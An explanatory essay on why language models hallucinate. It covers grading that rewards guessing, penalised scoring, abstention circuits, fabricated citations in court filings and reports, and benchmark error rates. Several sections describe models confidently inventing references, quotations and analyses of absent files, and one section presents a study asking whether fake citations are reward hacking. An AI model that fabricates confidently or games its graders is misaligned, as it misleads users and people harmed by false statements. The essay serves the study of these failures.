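Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, or about ten points over 3,650 such questions. In an OpenAI blog post, Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student who fills in every box on a multiple-choice exam because blanks earn nothing.

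The effect can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini got 24% of questions right, two percentage points more than gpt-5-thinking-mini. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it got 75% of the questions wrong, almost three times as many as the newer model. When Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison for the *Nature* article, GPT-5-mini scored 16.0% and o4-mini 20.6%. They then told both models that only right answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, while the accuracy of o4-mini, which had already been guessing, stayed at about 20%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it declined to guess, not because it had learned fewer facts.

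Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may earn only 3 or 4 points because it does not help the user, while a reply rated fair can earn 5 or 6 despite factual errors or hallucinations. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

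It is less clear how strongly such tests shape the models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in an OpenAI blog post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The influence is mostly indirect, because developers use scores to choose data, training methods and the version they release. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes this kind of selection from using a benchmark as a reward in reinforcement learning. The latter has a more direct effect, because training then strengthens whatever behaviour led to a lucky guess.

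### Stating the price of a mistake

Exam boards have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did and several Indian entrance exams have done. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L.

The expected score from answering is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the threshold t. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above t and abstain when it is below. The table applies this rule to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

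| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Threshold for answering (t) | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.00 |

The model should give this answer under the first three penalties and withhold it under a penalty of 9. Guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of −0.99 even with a penalty of 1.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues have a new proposal, an "open rubric" that states the penalty in the question. They would use it in mainstream benchmarks as well as in special tests for hallucination. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little damage, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. If the test hides its penalty, a model tuned for a confidence threshold of 50% will score lower than a more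 cautious one when the hidden threshold is 90%. If the test states the penalty, a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

They tested whether this would change which methods look worth adopting. In February 2026 they put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four frontier models, with and without a simple remedy. The remedy has the model answer each question twice and judge whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

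| Model | Ordinary accuracy, without → with remedy | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without → with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The remedy lowers every model's accuracy but raises its penalised score. Kalai and colleagues also scored the ordinary answers with an unstated penalty of 1, and those figures imply that the remedy cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14% and lowered its accuracy by seven points. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a method that removes two thirds of the errors.

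Most of the reversal comes from the penalty itself. Even when the penalty was unstated, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty without applying the remedy raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18, because the model abstained more. The article also reports that, under an open rubric, the remedy slightly improves scores when the penalty is zero. That comparison is weaker because it used a different remedy, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

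The results at higher penalties are less encouraging. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model gave fewer than three right answers for each wrong one. The models were strongly overconfident even though the instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer.

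This does not refute the main argument, since developers had trained these models under the old incentives. The experiment shows that a different scoring method would favour a known remedy on short factual questions, but not that a model trained under the new scoring would hallucinate much less.

### Whether a model can tell what it does not know

Better incentives can only work if models have some internal signal of which questions they will get right. There is good evidence that they do, although the signal is imperfect.

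Some of the evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit, or group of connected components, in Claude that produces "I don't know" by default. When a question concerns a person or thing the model has stored information about, a "known entities" feature switches the default off. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations happen when the feature does this by mistake. That would fit the birthday example, though that example involved another company's model. Kalai's name appears on many papers, so a model may treat him as known even though his birthday is not in its training text.

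Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the same kind of conflict in ten open models, using questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting passage was missing. Just before each model produced its first token, they compared its highest score among tokens that would begin an answer with its highest score among tokens that would begin an abstention. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases. When they paired an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the difference was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time, on average.

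Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. The components that promote answering act in the network's earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the abstaining components, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the wrong commitments to answer. But adding a small program that read the components' activity improved the choice between answering and abstaining by 12.2 percentage points and reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

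These results support the claim that developers can do more with what is already in the model. But a signal that ranks a pair of questions correctly 81% of the time will sometimes withhold a good answer or let a bad one through. The models were also small by current standards, and a question with no answer is, at least sometimes, easier to recognise than an ordinary question whose answer the model lacks.

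### The trouble with references

The singleton argument does not easily explain invented references. Publications tend to appear in many places, such as the author's website, a journal page and the bibliographies of later work, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues raise this problem and reply that the theorem gives only a minimum, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

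Studies of references suggest that repetition matters, but that a model needs a great deal of it. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for computer science papers and found that accuracy rose strongly with the number of citations, but that the model reproduced details almost word for word only for papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models recall highly cited papers first, and that larger models also recall less-cited ones. In *GhostCite* (2026), the references that came up most consistently were famous papers such as "U-Net". The share of invented references rose from 27.61% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025, partly because the newest papers came out after the models' training data ended.

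So models usually get the most cited works right but fail on the large middle group, papers that appear in the training text more than once but far fewer than a thousand times. The singleton bound sets no minimum error rate for this group, yet models still make many errors on it. Some of these errors look like mix-ups. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fabricated references that result from interference between similar papers, and *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found that author names were the least accurate field in every model it tested. Larger models, retrieval and abstention should all help with this group, but the bibliographic study made abstention almost impossible by requiring a formatted list with no explanations.

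In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the claim about incentives directly by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. Naboulsi fixed the hypotheses and methods of analysis in advance. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training. Explicitly requesting citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

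The rise in fabrication after post-training is hard to reconcile with the idea that fabrication is only a gap in the model's knowledge, because post-training does not remove knowledge on anything like this scale. But the low rate for base models may not reflect honesty, because a base model that ignores the request and continues the text in some other way produces no reference to get wrong. Naboulsi accepts that instruction-following could explain the results, since post-training teaches a model to supply what the user asks for. A more specific prediction, that the rise would be concentrated where fabrication is most tempting, failed both initially and after three more models were added.

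The study also used a simple scoring program trained on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the works existed. The program scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A careless grader would therefore reward fabrication. Naboulsi notes that proving real graders did so during training would take an experiment that changes the reward.

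### Would users accept it, and have developers changed?

Developers also have to please customers, who may not want an assistant that often declines to answer. WildBench's rubric may reflect what many users want. In the *Nature* comparison, GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of SimpleQA's questions. These are deliberately hard, but a customer who got no answer to most of their own questions might well switch to a rival that always gives one. If so, developers would still have a commercial incentive to build models that guess, even after the benchmarks were reformed.

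Some evidence on the other side shows that users do notice false answers and resent them. *My AI is Lying to Me*, an analysis of reviews of AI mobile apps, sorted 350 complaints about hallucination and found that the largest group, 38%, concerned factual errors. But the sample contains only complaints about hallucination, so it leaves out everyone who believed a false answer, and we can't tell from it whether the people who complained would have been angrier about "I don't know".

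In the SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check removed about two to four wrong answers for every right answer it lost, across the four models. A person looking up a drug dose should readily accept that tradeoff, but someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz and will check them anyway might not. Open rubrics would let the same model serve both, though Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The developer therefore has to choose a default, or the model has to infer the stakes from the request.

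Grading has changed a little since the preprint. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in 2026, includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of one point for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a newer benchmark, reports how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained. These are mostly additions of the kind that Kalai and colleagues consider insufficient, because the older accuracy tests remain in use. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* listed four prominent benchmarks that still gave no credit for declining to answer. All four date from 2021 or earlier, however, so they are weak evidence of what the leading developers now optimise for.

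Accuracy was also not the only thing that counted. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini before the preprint appeared, although its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly lower than o4-mini's. The release is some evidence that leaderboards don't force developers to build models that guess, and that developers can reduce guessing when they choose to.

Researchers are also working on training. *I-CALM* (2026) tries to encourage abstention without altering the model, but it also describes methods that reward abstention during training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to make models more truthful and appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Developers seldom publish the rewards they use, so it is hard to know how much commercial models already rely on ones like these.

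## The case that hallucination is a misuse problem

Unlike the explanations so far, the misuse argument concerns what the reader does with a model's answer. A language model produces likely text and is not a database, and its makers say openly that it gets things wrong. Someone who relies on an unchecked answer has therefore picked the wrong tool or skipped a step they knew about. People who hold this view accept that models state falsehoods, and most think users have no excuse because this is common knowledge.

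Daniel Castro is vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. In International Business Times' *AI Hallucinations Show The Human Using LLMs Has An Important Role* (August 2023), he applied the principle of *caveat emptor*, or "let the buyer beware", to chatbots. ITIF's page of the same title (2023) also gives his view that no AI will ever be 100% accurate, but that the systems will improve and people will learn to use them better.

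The programmer Simon Willison (2025) makes a more detailed case in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*. He often saw developers complain that a model had invented a function or a whole software library, and that they no longer trusted it to write code. Willison replied that these are the least harmful hallucinations, because the program fails as soon as it runs. The programmer can then fix the fault or paste the error message back into the model. Prose can't be tested this way, so readers need the skill to check facts themselves. Willison has little sympathy for people who say that reviewing every line takes longer than writing the code. He thinks they have neglected the skill of reading other people's code and should practise it.

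In the same post, Willison concedes that the real risk in code comes from mistakes that running the program does not immediately expose. He also notes that model-written code usually looks excellent, with sensible names and convincing comments. Krycho's rejoinder, *Yes, Hallucinations are the "Least Dangerous"—Exactly*, quotes both points against him. If the errors that crash a program are the least dangerous kind, a programmer who runs the code and sees it work has dealt only with that kind.

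### Wrong task, poor prompt, no check

The word "misuse" covers at least three failings, and they call for different remedies.

Some people give the model the wrong task. One couple used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up Mount Misen, on the Japanese island of Itsukushima. They set off at 15:00, as it had suggested, and found at the top that the ropeway they meant to take down had closed. They could have quickly checked the closing time in the operator's timetable. One Man and His Blog's *People still misuse AI* (2025) treats the story as proof that people misunderstand what AI does, but adds that the fault is not entirely theirs.

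Other tasks are wrong for a language model, however accurate it is. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, describes a police officer who uploaded a transcript of interviews to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the most tear-jerking victim statement possible, to secure the highest sentence. A victim's statement is supposed to be the victim's own account, so neither a better prompt nor a careful fact-check would have made this a proper use.

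A different failing is to write a poor prompt or leave out the necessary sources. In AI4SP's *AI Hallucinations*, a newsletter that calls hallucination a human skills problem, analysts traced the causes of errors in 1,800 user-reported interactions. They blamed users for 35% of the errors, citing biased prompts, poor context and badly structured questions, and blamed faults in the underlying information, such as outdated documents, for another 28%. This evidence is weak because the sample leaves out every error that nobody noticed, and it is hard to see how an analyst could tell a badly worded question from one the model handled badly. Even at face value, the figures attribute almost two thirds of the errors to causes other than the user.

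Supplying the sources does not always help, because the model may never receive them. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, explains that a file upload can fail without warning, and the assistant then produces an analysis of the missing file. When testers deleted the images in OpenAI's own tests, its o3 model still answered questions about them 86.7% of the time. A user can therefore attach a contract, as those who blame misuse recommend, and still get an invented answer about clause 12.

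The third failing is skipping the check. Hugh Stephens, on the media-law blog Inforrm (2025), says academics have a "pretty simple" solution, which is not to cite sources they didn't consult. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* makes the same point about lawyers. They have always had a duty to supervise work produced in their name, whether by a typist, a junior colleague or a program, so the profession needs to follow its existing rules rather than write new ones.

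### How courts treat invented citations

Courts have mostly taken the view that Stephens and LexBlog recommend. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases* that two lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for legal research because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up.

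Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion. He punished them for the original error, and also for failing in their duty to check what they filed and for standing by the opinions after others had questioned them. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT about it, and screenshots in the court record show its reply that the case was real.

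In 2023 a lawyer could still plead ignorance of AI's risks. By 2026 a judge had fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course, and written that such ignorance "is no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who teaches in Paris, has kept a public database of such decisions since 2025. It held 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). An entry normally requires that a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, though Charlotin includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate for models or lawyers, because it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that no court discussed, and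 because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, broke down the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Many entries ended in a warning, and only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Where a court ordered a payment, the median was $3,000.

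The misuse argument applies better to lawyers than to people without one. Lawyers are trained to look up cases and have a duty to do so. People without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case, or that a chatbot can invent one, and it is hard to accuse them of skipping a step they may never have been taught. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that people often use AI in court because they can't get a lawyer.

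### The signature, not the prompt

The largest payment by American lawyers in the database, $110,204, comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* describes the two orders, dated December 2025 and March 2026. The plaintiffs' side filed three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed eight invented quotations to real authorities. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke fined the lead lawyer $15,500, at $500 per case and $1,000 per quotation. He then made two lawyers pay $94,704 of the other side's legal fees and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

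Clarke went beyond the fixed fines because lawyers weigh risks and rewards for a living, he wrote, and some might decide that $500 per fake case was worth paying to have a chatbot do their research. He was also angry that the lead lawyer had filed amended briefs that deleted the invented cases but kept the claims about the law that those cases were supposed to support.

The court never established who had used the AI. Clarke thought it was probably the client, and the lead lawyer later told the court that he had never used it. The second lawyer was on the case because the lead lawyer had no licence in Oregon. He told a reporter that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Clarke still made him pay $14,206 because he had chosen not to oversee the work. The plaintiffs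 appealed in July 2026.

In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states put the principle in general terms in *Lnu v. Blanche*. It held that a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally doesn't matter whether a program or a person made up the citation. This is a sensible rule for courts, which need someone to answer for each document. But a judge can apply it without asking why the model produced the false citation, so such rulings aren't evidence of what causes hallucination.

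### Google's own words

A Munich court reached a very different result about the company that runs the model. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a German publisher's name and the German word for a scam. Above the links, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from search results. It began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and connected it with companies that trap people in unwanted subscriptions.

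PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the Munich Regional Court's written judgment of 28 May 2026, which held that the overview was Google's own content and not a mere display of search results. This matters because German courts have usually held search engines liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. None of the pages Google linked to made the connection that the overview made, and the first source listed did not mention the publisher at all. The court barred Google from repeating most of the contested claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

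Google's lawyers made the misuse argument, saying that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered with a doctrine from German press law about people who read only the front page. Under that doctrine, a publisher is responsible for a statement that is complete in itself, even if a diligent reader could disprove it with further research. The court added that the overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if users had to verify every link.

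The defence was also weak because the publisher had not asked Google anything. "Let the buyer beware" is advice to people who choose to rely on a product, and it cannot protect a third party whose reputation the product damages.

The ruling is preliminary. Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal and stressed that the decision was not yet final. The company still maintains that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The publisher had complained to Google in February, before going to court, and the judges left open whether Google would have been liable without that notice. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that a false overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed that case because the overview was not false.

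The American sanctions put the fault on users and the Munich ruling puts it on a developer, but in each case the court held responsible whoever presented the false statement to others as their own. A lawyer does this by signing a brief, and Google did it by placing the summary at the top of its page. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders draw the same conclusion in a passage that Willison reproduces in *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*. They argue that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and that it should not escape liability by using a program instead.

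### Deloitte's refund

The same principle applies in commerce. In 2025 the Australian government published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report examined the computer system the government uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. An academic noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that its staff had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund part of the fee.

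This is a very clear case of misuse. The client had paid for expertise, the authors were professionals, and a search for each title would have exposed the invented references. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, covers a similar embarrassment at KPMG, one of Deloitte's main rivals, and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, lists five times AI hallucinations embarrassed governments.

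Commentators draw opposite lessons from such stories. AI4SP's newsletter opens with twenty fake references in a consulting firm's report to a government and concludes that people lack skills. Hetzscholdt lists Deloitte's refund among the costs that developers pass on to everyone else. In Hetzscholdt's account, developers tolerate invented answers because users notice refusals and complain, while a made-up answer looks like success. Both the model and Deloitte's staff were at fault, since the model should not have invented the references and the staff should have looked them up.

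### Is predictable misuse a design fault?

The misuse argument attributes careless use to users, but product safety engineers treat it as a matter of product design. European Union law on machinery requires manufacturers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the instructions that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. The manufacturer must first design the hazard out as far as possible, then add guards, and only then warn users about the remaining danger, so a warning label on a saw does not make up for a missing guard.

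Chatbots are not machinery, but the analogy is uncomfortable for developers. The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a warning label. A model that abstains when unsure would be a design change, and a program that looks up each citation before the user sees it would be a guard.

This misuse is now foreseeable. When the *Mata* story broke, Willison expected it to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post about Charlotin's database, he called that assumption naive.

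A defender of the misuse view can reply that the number of users has grown as well. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer trainees at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If nearly everybody uses a tool and a few hundred lawyers a year get into trouble with it, the tool may be a good one that some people handle badly. That is a fair defence of using AI in law, but a weaker one of any particular design, because American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. One candidate is the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA, which gives up some accuracy for far fewer wrong answers. Whether that tradeoff is reasonable depends on the use, and developers can fairly object that SimpleQA tests short factual questions, not legal research.

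Another objection is that the answers describe invented cases in the same confident wording as real ones, complete with a court, a date and a page number, so the reader sees no reason in the text to check. The Munich judges relied on this when they observed that the overview contained no hint that it was unreliable.

AI errors can get past someone who does check, as Steven Rosenbaum's experience shows. His book about AI and truth came out in May 2026, after five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. As he recounts in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), 26 of its quotations did not hold up. He and his editors had caught the crude errors, such as dead links, but missed some that read well. By his account, he had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and it altered some quotations in the process. Few people would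 call polishing a sentence the wrong task for a language model. Social Science Space notes that even Grammarly, which many people use for proofreading, is among the tools in the court cases.

Stephens replies bluntly to this sort of story that anyone who cannot detect a fabricated response is in trouble. A kinder version is that professionals have always had to deal with confident people who are wrong, and they learn to check the substance whatever the tone. Checking works for citations, because a lawyer can follow the rule "read the case before you cite it" without noticing anything odd. It works less well when a document contains hundreds of small claims and the reader must decide which ones to look up.

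Sellers' marketing has also weakened the claim that everyone knows the limits. Companies had promoted AI research tools for lawyers as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations before Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested such tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. The tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. Lawyers who bought one had not mistaken a chatbot for a legal database, because the seller had offered them a legal database with a chatbot attached and promised that it was safe. Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 American lawyers' entries that name a tool involve a product sold to lawyers, and Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers increasingly name the product they hold responsible.

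Courts have not accepted this as an excuse. In *United States v. Farris*, in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using an AI research assistant from the publisher Westlaw, and the appeals court said the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. The court was right about the lawyer's duty to the court, but a lawyer's negligence does not excuse a seller's false advertising, so the ruling leaves open what the seller owes the lawyer.

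Finally, some users never chose an AI tool. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court in London. A guest post, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), quotes the newspaper as understanding that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search. Such answers can also mislead someone checking a citation. According to Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks such rulings, the court in *Doiban*, an Oregon appeal, found that a Google search is no substitute for a legal database because Google's AI summaries can confirm that an invented case exists. The misuse argument still applies to the prosecutor, but more narrowly, because her mistake was citing a case without reading it rather than picking the wrong tool.

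### Blame and cause

Suppose two lawyers receive the same ChatGPT draft, which cites an invented case. One looks the case up and deletes it, and the other files the draft and is fined. The difference in their conduct explains why the error reached a judge, but it didn't cause the error, because the model had made the same one for both lawyers. The second lawyer's misuse is a good reason for the fine, but it doesn't show that the model works properly.

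The cause of hallucinated filings can also change while the professional duty stays the same. By Charlotin's count, cases with hallucinated filings fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he had logged 117 for the fourth by late November. Robert reports that Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline and regards hallucination as mostly a technical issue. If he is right, fewer false citations reached the courts mainly because the models produced fewer, while professional rules hardly changed.

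The decline is probably smaller than it looks. On 17 May the database listed 1,455 decisions, but the November figures imply that courts had issued roughly 1,600 by that date, so Charlotin found many of them only later. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing colleagues fined, which would support the misuse view, but the counts can't separate that effect from late discovery.

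The kind of error may be changing too. Hicks distinguishes a case that doesn't exist from a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point. Anyone can catch an invented case with a free online search, but catching a misused one requires reading the decision closely and understanding it. A lawyer who only checks that every case exists will miss the second kind of error and file it in good faith.

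## How often current models hallucinate, and what changes the rate

The three explanations of hallucination imply different trends in error rates. If the method itself causes hallucination, rates should level off whatever developers try. If training and grading cause it, rates should fall once developers reward abstention. If misuse causes it, a careful person with a suitable tool should see almost no false answers. The impossibility proofs don't give a minimum error rate, so measurement can only test the practical claim that developers can't do much about hallucination.

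### Right, wrong and unanswered

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, built a test of factual knowledge that separates wrong answers from abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which come from authoritative academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer without web search, so the test measures what they have stored and whether they abstain when they lack an answer.

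A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. Three figures follow from those marks:

- Accuracy = correct / all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)
- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it abstains on every question or gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

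The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86%, a figure that OpenAI "didn't lead with", according to a complaint in the newsletter karozieminski. Artificial Analysis put the model's accuracy at 57%, the highest of any model at the time. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or 37% of all questions, for a net score of 57 − 37 = 20. It abstained or gave a partial answer on only 6% of all questions, so about 39% of the full answers it gave were wrong, not 86%.

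The rate can also rise when a model makes no additional mistakes. Suppose a model gets 79 out of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it declined, it still gets 12 wrong, but the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%.

The current leader has roughly those figures. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the latest version of Artificial Analysis' test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum reasoning effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its accuracy can't be much above 66%, because its net score would then be in the top three, which are all Fable 5.2 at different settings.

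| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | at most about 66% | 4% | at most about 4% |

Fable 5.2 answers many more questions correctly, but it also gives at least roughly three times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A model can also have a low rate even if it stores few facts. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A model that small can't store many obscure facts, so it presumably declines most of the questions.

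Scores from different versions of the test, such as GPT-5.5's 20 on the old one and Fable 5.2's 67 on the new one, aren't comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between models, dropped the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result. Scores can also shift slightly within a version. Claude Fable 5's net score was 40 in June 2026, but the accuracy and hallucination rate the company reported in September imply 43. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in between, which may explain the difference.

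### A year of new models

Hallucination rates have continued to improve. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test first appeared, in November 2025, all but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones. A few days later, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, the best net score on that version of the test was about 43.

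However, most of that gain could have come from models knowing more, and the hallucination rate has both risen and fallen. The table compares four 2026 models with their predecessors on the original version of the test.

| New model | Predecessor | Change in hallucination rate | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Gemini 3 Pro | down 38 points | |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% → 51% | accuracy up 4 points |
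| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | up 14 points, to 50% | net score up 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 63.6% → 72.6% | accuracy 65.4% → 67.2% |

GPT-6 Astra is the strongest evidence for the view that developers can fix the problem. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) notes that its hallucination rate fell without a loss of accuracy. Because the model also answered more questions correctly, it had fewer left to get wrong, so the share of all questions it answered wrongly must have fallen by at least 45%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of similar size for Google's model.

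Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, hallucinated more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes Opus 5's higher rate to the model answering more often when it is uncertain. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Compared with Fable 5, its share of right answers rose by 1.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers rose by about the same amount, so its net score did not change. The older model was better for people who consider a wrong answer worse than no answer.

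Within the same few weeks, one company's hallucination rate fell by 41 points and another's rose by 9. Next-token prediction alone does not easily explain this, because all these models predict tokens. They differ in how readily they answer when unsure, which developers set in post-training, whether on purpose or as a side effect. This favours the training-and-grading account, but it is weaker evidence about grading in particular because a release can differ from its predecessor in many ways.

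Grading is changing. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which developers like to lead, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination on that test. The incentive is slightly crude, because learning a new answer can lower a model's score. By the arithmetic above, if a model with Fable 5.2's figures learned the answer to one more question in a hundred, having previously declined that question, it would gain 0.10 points on the index for accuracy but lose 0.14 because its hallucination rate would rise.

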